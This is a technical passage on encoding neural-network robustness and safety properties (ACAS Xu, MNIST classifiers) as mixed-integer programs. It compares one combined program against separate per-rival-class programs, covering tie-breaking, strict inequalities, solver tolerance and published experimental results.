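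If a network's decision feeds a controller that turns an aircraft at a fixed rate tₖ for advisory k, the chosen rate is t₁d₁ + … + t₅d₅, which is linear in the selectors dₖ. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next, so a program that covers two consecutive decisions must include every network that the first decision could select. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar problem with a database index in which one network chooses the next. Verifiers handled this switch between networks poorly or not at all, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead.

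### Ties between classes

The constraints above allow either selector to equal 1 when two classes tie for the highest score. Suppose a modeller compares a network with an exact copy of itself on the same input. If classes 1 and 2 can tie, the solver can choose class 1 for one copy and class 2 for the other, and so report a disagreement that cannot happen.

Implementations break ties by a fixed rule. The numerical library NumPy, for example, returns the lowest tied index. Encoding this rule requires the predicted class to score strictly higher than every class with a lower index and at least as high as every class with a higher index. Kresse and colleagues use the opposite rule and choose the highest tied index.

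Their networks consist of logic gates, and the score of a class is the number of its output bits that equal 1. Scores are therefore whole numbers, and "strictly higher" means "higher by at least 1". In an ordinary network, one class can lead another by an arbitrarily small amount, so the modeller has no minimum lead to encode.

Using a small threshold δ in place of 1 can make the encoding unsound. With two classes and the lowest-index rule, selecting class 1 requires s₁ ≥ s₂, and selecting class 2 requires s₂ ≥ s₁ + δ. If class 2 leads by δ/2, neither class can be selected, so the program excludes an input that can occur. Allowing both selectors at a tie is safer for a proof, and any proposed counterexample can then be checked with the real tie-breaking rule.

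### Strict inequalities

MILP solvers accept ≤, ≥ and =, but not < or >. A strict inequality can leave a problem without an optimal solution. For example, there is no largest x with x < 1.

If a tie counts as a violation, as in the three-class example, the negation contains only ≥ and causes no difficulty. If a tie is acceptable, for instance because the tie-breaking rule favours the correct class, a violation requires s₂ > s₁. The modeller then has to replace this condition:

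| Condition in the program | If the program is infeasible | If it has a solution |
|---|---|---|
| s₂ ≥ s₁ | class 2 never wins or ties | class 2 wins or ties |
| s₂ ≥ s₁ + δ | class 2 never leads by δ or more | class 2 wins |

The first choice gives valid proofs but may return a tie as a counterexample. Ties can occur over a whole region of inputs, because a ReLU outputs exactly 0 for all negative inputs. Suppose s₁ − s₂ = max(x, 0), with x between −1 and 1. Class 2 never wins, but the two classes tie for every x ≤ 0. The program therefore has a solution, and the verifier cannot prove that class 2 never wins.

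With the second choice and δ = 0.001, the program is infeasible, which is correct here. But if s₂ − s₁ = 0.0005·max(x, 0), the program is still infeasible even though class 2 wins for every positive x, so infeasibility does not prove that class 2 never wins.

In exact arithmetic, the verifier can avoid both problems by maximizing s₂ − s₁. The maximum is 0 in the first example and 0.0005 in the second, so only the second network violates the property. For a group of inequalities, such as the four in property 3, the solver maximizes a variable t that cannot exceed any of the differences y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₁, y₄ − y₁ and y₅ − y₁. A positive maximum means y₁ can be strictly the lowest score.

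VNN-LIB 2.0 allows strict comparisons, so a tool needs a way to handle them. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new entrant in 2026, could not yet read them.

### Solver tolerance

The solver's tolerance for small constraint violations also matters near a tie. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and the constraint s₂ ≥ s₁, the solver may return an input where class 1 still leads by 10⁻⁶. A threshold of δ = 10⁻⁷ is smaller than the tolerance, so it would not prevent this. Even δ = 10⁻⁵ may be too small, because later weights can amplify errors from earlier layers.

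The sign of the threshold also differs between counterexamples and proofs. To find a counterexample in which small errors do not change the winner, the verifier can require s₂ ≥ s₁ + δ. For a proof, it should instead show that s₂ ≥ s₁ − δ is infeasible. Class 1 then leads by more than δ, and the proof still holds if the total numerical error in the difference between the scores is below δ. If the largest value of s₂ − s₁ lies between −δ and δ, neither test decides the query.

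When the top scores are nearly tied, rerunning the network on a proposed counterexample does not always determine which class scores highest. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's fixed reference software makes the result reproducible, but another implementation might still give a different class the highest score.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the variable types in a query specify the arithmetic. If all variables have the type "real", the tool may treat the network as a function of real numbers, and the user accepts that the verdict may not hold for the floating-point network. A type such as "float32" means the query is about the network as it runs. A MILP uses real arithmetic, so a proof for a float32 query also needs a bound on the network's rounding errors.

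## One program for all rival classes or one program per class

A classifier with ten classes has nine rival classes that could cause a violation. A verifier can encode the choice among them in one mixed-integer program or solve nine programs, one for each rival. Both methods are exact, but they differ in how much of the search they repeat and how tightly they relax the choice of rival.

Here c is the correct class, fⱼ is the score of class j, and gⱼ = f_c − fⱼ is the margin of c over rival j. An input violates robustness if gⱼ ≤ 0 for at least one rival, so a tie counts as a violation.

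### The case for one program

Tjeng and colleagues compare the correct class with the largest rival score. Apart from their treatment of ties, their program searches for an input with

f_c ≤ t, where t is the maximum of fⱼ over all rivals j

and encodes t with one selector per rival, as for a pooling window. For ten classes this takes nine selectors, the variable t and 20 constraints.

The program can be smaller, because it needs only one direction of the maximum. The constraints t ≥ fⱼ stop t from being too small, but a value of t below the true maximum does no harm here. If such a t is still at least f_c, the correct class does not win. The upper limits on t are necessary, since without them the solver could make t as large as it liked and report every input as a violation. Dropping the lower limits and substituting for t leaves

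f_c − fⱼ ≤ Mⱼ·(1 − aⱼ),  aⱼ ∈ {0, 1}  for every rival j

a₁ + … + a_K ≥ 1

where K is the number of rivals and Mⱼ is an upper bound on gⱼ. If aⱼ = 1, rival j scores at least as high as the correct class. Conversely, if rival j does so on some input, setting aⱼ = 1 and every other selector to 0 satisfies all the constraints. Ten classes now take nine selectors and ten constraints.

The constants can sometimes be smaller than the bounds on the margins. Mⱼ only has to be at least gⱼ when another rival i wins, and then f_c ≤ fᵢ, so gⱼ is at most fᵢ − fⱼ. Suppose the correct score can reach 10 and two rivals each score between 0 and 4. The bound on each margin is 10, but a constant of 4 is enough. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues gives 4 because it computes its constants from the rivals' scores alone. A modeller who uses the smaller program should therefore take whichever is smaller, the margin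 bound or the constant computed from the rivals' scores.

Bunel and colleagues encode the property to be verified as extra layers of the network. A property that joins conditions with "or" holds if the largest of several linear quantities is positive, so they append a linear layer and a max-pooling unit to compute that maximum. For "and", they need the smallest quantity, which is minus the maximum of the negated quantities. Repeating these steps turns any formula built from linear inequalities into a network with one output, and the property holds if that output is always positive. Robust classification is an "and" over the rival classes, so its output is the smallest margin, f_c − t.

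An "or" in the property itself needs no selectors in a MILP. Such a property fails only if every alternative fails, so the maximum must be at most 0, and the lower limits on the maximum are enough to express this. For example, a violation of ACAS Xu property 3 is a single group of four inequalities. A converter that fully encodes every appended max-pooling unit would add binary variables to this query for no benefit.

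The main argument for one program is that all rivals can share the search. Fixing a ReLU to one of its two cases narrows the set of possible outputs for every rival at once, whereas a solver with nine separate programs may repeat the same split nine times. A single program that minimizes the smallest margin also finds the worst case over all rivals, and a bad input found for one rival gives a bound that helps discard subproblems for the others.

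The same applies when the verifier looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification, a problem that Tjeng and colleagues also solve. If the solver finds an adversarial example at distance 0.08, it can skip larger distances for every rival class. Separate programs can use this limit too, but only if the verifier passes it from one program to the next.

### The case for separate programs

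A program for a single rival j needs no selectors. It encodes the network and either includes the inequality gⱼ ≤ 0 or minimizes gⱼ, in which case the verifier checks the sign of the minimum. The nine programs can run on nine machines with no communication between them, and the verifier can stop all of them when one finds a violation. It can also start with the rival with the smallest known bound on its margin, or the one that an attack algorithm came closest to reaching. But if the image is robust, every program has to finish.

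Requiring a specific rival to win can simplify the network before the search starts. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between −4 and 6, rival 1 can win only if that input is at least 5, and rival 2 can win only if it is at most −3. The program for rival 1 can treat the ReLU as always active, and the program for rival 2 can treat it as always inactive, so neither needs a binary variable for it. A combined program needs one because both cases remain possible until the solver fixes a selector.

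DNNV, the tool by Shriver and colleagues, extends the idea of separate queries to arbitrary properties. It negates the property, writes the result in disjunctive normal form and builds one network for each group:

1. It writes the group's output conditions as inequalities Aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ, where y is the network's output.
2. It appends a layer with one unit per inequality, which computes ReLU(Aᵢ·y − bᵢ). This is 0 if the inequality holds and positive otherwise.
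3. It adds two outputs. One is the sum of these units, and the other is always 0.
4. It asks a verifier to prove that the sum is greater than 0 for every input that the group allows.

For property 3, the sum is ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + ReLU(y₁ − y₃) + ReLU(y₁ − y₄) + ReLU(y₁ − y₅). It equals 0 exactly when y₁ is the lowest score, so proving that it is always positive rules out the violation. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the new ones do. Their proof replaces a strict limit with the next smaller representable number, which exists in floating-point arithmetic but not among the real numbers.

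A MILP can impose the group's inequalities directly, without the extra layer. This is also numerically safer. The sum is never negative, so it equals 0 both for a clear violation and for an input on the boundary, and a solver that tolerates small errors may accept a tiny positive sum as 0.

The number of separate queries can also become a problem. Nine are manageable, but the earlier object-detection formula would need 3.2 million networks for one grid cell, while a single program would need 100 binary variables.

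### How loosely the selectors relax the choice

In the LP relaxation of the combined program, take a point where every margin gⱼ is positive and at most Mⱼ, so that the correct class wins. The constraint for rival j then allows aⱼ to be any fraction up to 1 − gⱼ/Mⱼ. The selectors can sum to at least 1 if these K limits do, which gives the condition

g₁/M₁ + … + g_K/M_K ≤ K − 1

The relaxation accepts every such point as a possible violation.

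For two rivals with M = (4, 3.5) and margins g = (2, 1.5), the left-hand side is 2/4 + 1.5/3.5, or about 0.93, which is below 1. Setting a₁ = a₂ = 0.5 gives the constraints g₁ ≤ 2 and g₂ ≤ 1.75, which both margins satisfy. The point is therefore feasible in the relaxation, even though the correct class leads both rivals by at least 1.5.

The relaxation gets weaker as the number of rivals grows. With two rivals, it accepts any point where the ratios of the margins to their constants average at most 1/2. The limit rises to 8/9 with nine rivals and 99.9% with 999, so the relaxed selectors exclude almost nothing when there are many classes.

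Separate programs do not have this weakness. Let R be the relaxation of the network, and let Rⱼ be the part of R where gⱼ ≤ 0. The program for rival j starts by checking whether Rⱼ is empty. The tightest convex relaxation of the choice among rivals is the convex hull of the union of R₁, …, R_K, which is empty exactly when every Rⱼ is empty. The K separate relaxations therefore prove robustness whenever the convex hull would. They also give the same bound on any linear objective, because the maximum of a linear function over the hull is the largest of its maxima over the K parts.

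The combined relaxation can never be tighter than this. It contains each Rⱼ, since the solver can set aⱼ = 1 and the other selectors to 0. It is also convex, so it contains their hull. It can be looser. In the example, if R only allows margins of at least 2 and 1.5, both R₁ and R₂ are empty, but the point (2, 1.5) may still satisfy the combined relaxation.

Branching on the selectors removes the difference. If the solver sets a₁ = 1, it must satisfy g₁ ≤ 0, which is impossible in the example. If it sets a₁ = 0, then a₂ must be 1, and g₂ ≤ 0 is impossible too. The solver has then checked R₁ and R₂ one after the other, as the separate programs do, but it has solved three linear programs instead of two. For K rivals, branching this way takes up to 2K − 1 linear programs, or 17 for nine rivals.

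### Shared and repeated branching

A solver that branches on all the selectors before any ReLU effectively solves a separate program for each rival class. A solver that branches on ReLUs first can share those splits among the rivals. The better order depends on whether different rivals need the same splits.

Suppose there are nine rival classes, and the relaxation can rule out each one only after the solver has fixed three particular ReLUs. The table counts the linear programs in two extreme cases. In the last row, the combined relaxation discards a subproblem as soon as every rival is impossible there, without branching on selectors.

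| Method | All rivals need the same three ReLUs | Each rival needs three different ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | 135 | 135 |
| One program, selectors first | 143 | 143 |
| One program, ReLUs only | 15 | about 268 million |

Each separate program has a search tree of 15 subproblems, so the nine programs have 135 in total. A single combined program that branches on the selectors first adds eight more. If the solver has to fix the same ReLUs for every rival, one shared tree of 15 subproblems is enough. If it has to fix different ReLUs for each rival, a solver that does not branch on the selectors has to fix all 27, which produces 2²⁷ final subproblems.

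The saving in the first column depends on how tight the relaxation of the selectors is. If it is too loose at each of the eight final subproblems, the solver needs up to 17 linear programs for each. With the seven earlier subproblems, the total is up to 7 + 8·17 = 143, slightly more than for separate programs. So sharing splits may save nothing, even when every rival needs the same ones.

Real networks probably lie between these extremes, because all rivals depend on the same hidden layers but weight their units differently. A solver's general branching rules may treat the selectors like any other variables. Most MILP solvers let the user assign branching priorities, so a modeller can test both orders on the same program.

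### Eliminating rival classes

Both methods benefit if the verifier rules out some rivals before the search. Tjeng and colleagues compare bounds on individual class scores and drop a rival if its upper bound is below the lower bound of some other class. If that other class is the correct one, the dropped rival can never outscore it. If the other class is also a rival, it outscores the correct class whenever the dropped rival does, so testing that other rival is enough.

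This test misses relations between the scores. Suppose the correct class scores s + 1 and a rival scores s, where s is the output of a hidden unit and can take any value from 0 to 10. The correct score ranges from 1 to 11 and the rival's from 0 to 10, so their ranges overlap and the test keeps the rival. But the margin is always 1, so a test that directly bounds the margin eliminates the rival.

To bound the margin, the verifier subtracts the rival's row of final-layer weights from the correct class's row and treats the result as a single output. In the example, both classes give s a weight of 1, so the weights cancel and only the constant 1 remains. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact margin. For rivals that this bound does not rule out, the same calculation gives a smaller constant. In a similar pair where the margin ranged from −1 to 1, the score bounds could give a constant of 10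 or more, while bounding the margin gives 1.

With the same bounding method, the margin test eliminates every rival that the comparison with the correct class's score would, because the margin is never smaller than the correct score's lower bound minus the rival's upper bound. The margin test also takes no more work for ten classes. Bounding ten scores by linear programming requires 20 linear programs, while finding the lowest values of the nine margins requires nine, and finding their highest values for the constants requires at most nine more.

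Minimizing the margin over the relaxed network is also the first step of the separate program for that rival. A combined program that begins with the linear-programming margin test therefore checks every Rⱼ once, leaving only the rivals that separate programs could not rule out without branching either. Any advantage of separate programs must come during branching, when fixing some ReLUs rules out a rival but the combined relaxation still allows it. The verifier could repeat the margin test at those subproblems, but this would require solving more linear programs.

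If only one rival class remains, the two methods are the same. If two remain, the combined program needs only two selectors, and the threshold in the relaxation condition falls from 8/9 to 1/2.

The main measurements of elimination come from Tjeng and colleagues' 2019 experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by at most 0.1. They used the test on separate scores. In the table, "certified" training minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss, and "adversarial" training uses adversarial examples.

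| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rivals eliminated, out of 9 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
| Fully connected, two layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| Fully connected, one layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

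All figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages over images. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification takes less time when the verifier eliminates more classes, but this doesn't always hold. The verifier eliminates the most rival classes for the large convolutional network, yet takes about 13 times as long on it as on the small one, for which it eliminates almost as many.

The number of unstable ReLUs varies along with the number of rivals, so the table cannot isolate the effect of eliminating rivals. The first and last rows come closest to a controlled comparison because their networks have similar numbers of unstable ReLUs. The network with no eliminated rivals took nearly seven times as long. But the two networks also differ in architecture and training, and the one in the last row has many weights close to 0, which slowed the solver in a separate test.

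There is also little reason to change methods for the easiest networks in the table. On the small convolutional network with certified training, the combined program took 0.08 seconds to solve. Separate programs could share the bounds, so even if they took nine times as long to solve, they would add only about 0.64 seconds per image. The choice matters more for networks on which the solver has to branch extensively.

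### A direct comparison on binarized networks

In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) compared one program covering all nine rival classes with nine separate programs, one per class. Binarized networks use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, and each hidden unit has two possible outputs, which the program represents as 0 and 1.

Kim and Luedtke do not use big-M constraints to choose the rival. Let x be the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let Dₜ·x + eₜ be the amount by which rival t leads the correct class. A selector zₜ chooses the rival, and each rival receives its own copy vₜ of the last hidden layer:

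maximize the sum over all t of Dₜ·vₜ + eₜzₜ

subject to z₁ + … + z_K = 1,  v₁ + … + v_K = x,  0 ≤ vₜᵢ ≤ zₜ for every unit i

If zₛ = 1, all other selectors are 0, so their copies are 0 too. The copy vₛ must then equal x, and the objective is the lead of rival s. The network is robust if the maximum is not positive.

This is the extended formulation of a maximum with the last hidden layer as its input, except that each copy can range over the whole box of possible values. It avoids the looseness of the big-M selectors when every margin is positive over that box. Every rival's lead is then negative there, and the relaxed objective is an average of such leads, so it is also negative and the relaxation proves robustness.

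Branching also updates the copies. Fixing unit i to 0 sets every vₜᵢ to 0, and fixing it to 1 sets every vₜᵢ to zₜ. This updates the relaxation for all rivals at once, whereas a constant Mⱼ set at the start of the search stays the same. But the formulation copies only the last hidden layer, so it can still mix values for different rivals that earlier layers could not produce, and separate programs remain at least as tight.

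For nine rivals and a last hidden layer of 100 units, the copies add 900 variables and about 1,000 constraints, while the big-M version adds ten constraints. The same construction works for ReLU networks if the limits on vₜᵢ become lᵢzₜ and uᵢzₜ, where lᵢ and uᵢ are bounds on the output of unit i.

Kim and Luedtke trained nine binarized networks on MNIST and tested ten images per network, one for each digit. They limited the sum of all pixel changes to ε and used a binary search to find values of ε that made the queries difficult. Both methods used Gurobi 10.0.3, with a time limit per query of one hour for the combined program and 400 seconds for each of the nine separate programs. The table shows four of the nine networks. Times are shifted geometric means over the queries that both methods attempted, and the last two columns give the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness,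 on average.

| Units in hidden layers | Queries | Separate: time | Combined: time | Separate: largest ε | Combined: largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 60 | 153 s | 29 s | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 20 | 1,421 s | 359 s | 1.60 | 5.45 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 56 | 987 s | 287 s | 5.55 | 6.35 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 18 | 2,852 s | 711 s | 0.64 | 2.17 |

The combined program was 3.3 to 6.5 times as fast as the separate programs across all nine networks. It reached its time limit on 39 of 399 queries, while at least one separate program reached its limit on 121. The result also held when the limit applied to the change in each individual pixel. Under this limit, the largest ε on the network in the third row was 0.026 for the combined program and 0.018 for the separate ones.

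This is good evidence that the benefit of sharing one search can outweigh the drawback of a larger program, but the experiment favours the combined program in some respects. A separate program could not use time that another had left over. If one rival needed 500 seconds and the other eight needed ten seconds each, the separate method would fail after using less than a sixth of its hour, whereas the combined program could spend the whole hour on the difficult rival. This may explain part of the large difference in ε for the network in the second row.

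The reported times for the separate method cover all nine programs, so they do not reflect the time that running them in parallel would save. Since the combined program was less than nine times as fast on every network, nine machines could finish the separate programs sooner than one machine could finish the combined program, if the work divides fairly evenly. Kim and Luedtke also do not describe eliminating rival classes before the search. Doing so would remove some of the separate programs but would also shrink the combined one, so its effect on the comparison is hard to predict.

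Kim and Luedtke also improved the combined program by adding constraints, which they derived one layer at a time by proving that a unit always has the same output or that two units can never have a certain combination of outputs. Over 445 queries, these constraints reduced the program's average time from 212 to 25.5 seconds and its average number of subproblems from 9,228 to about 7. The constraints describe the hidden layers and hold for every rival class, so separate programs could use them too. Kim and Luedtke dropped the separate method before this part of the study, so it is unclear whether the combined program would still outperform it.

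A binarized unit jumps from one value to the other, while a ReLU is continuous and has a much tighter relaxation on a short interval. ReLU networks may therefore need a different amount of branching, which would change how much they benefit from sharing it across rival classes.

### Specialized verifiers

Verifiers based on linear bound propagation can also treat the nine margins as outputs of one final linear layer and bound them together, reusing the bounds on the hidden layers. After each ReLU split, the verifier recomputes the margins and discards the rivals that can no longer win. It stops splitting a subproblem when no rival is left.

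This method shares the ReLU splits without relaxing any selectors. In the earlier example with three common ReLUs, it would build a single tree of 15 subproblems and compute up to nine margins in each. That is the same total of 135 bounds as for separate programs, but a GPU can compute the nine margins in parallel. If the rivals need different splits, the tree can still grow much larger than the separate trees, and a separate search for each rival would work better.

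Published competition results do not show how often tools use this method or which strategy works best, because the competition scores each query as a whole. Under the 2022 rules that Brix and colleagues describe, a tool received ten points for a correct verdict and none for ruling out only eight of nine rival classes. The result tables of Kaulen and colleagues give one time per tool and query, not the time spent on each condition of an "or".

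### The missing comparison for ReLU networks

Tjeng and colleagues use a single program for all rival classes in their experiments on adversarial accuracy. Kim and Luedtke compare the two methods directly, but only on binarized networks. Neither study compares them on a ReLU network.

Such an experiment would compute the bounds once, eliminate rivals with the margin test and give the same survivors to every method. It would compare separate programs with three combined programs: the largest-rival encoding, the smaller big-M version and the version that copies the last hidden layer. The combined programs should run with and without branching priority for the selectors. Every method should have the same total computing time per query, which the separate programs could divide as needed.

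The experimenters would have to report total computing time as well as elapsed time, because running the programs in parallel reduces only elapsed time. They should also report results for robust and vulnerable images separately, because the average over all images depends heavily on how many are robust. Every separate program has to finish on a robust image, whereas the first violation found ends the query on a vulnerable one.
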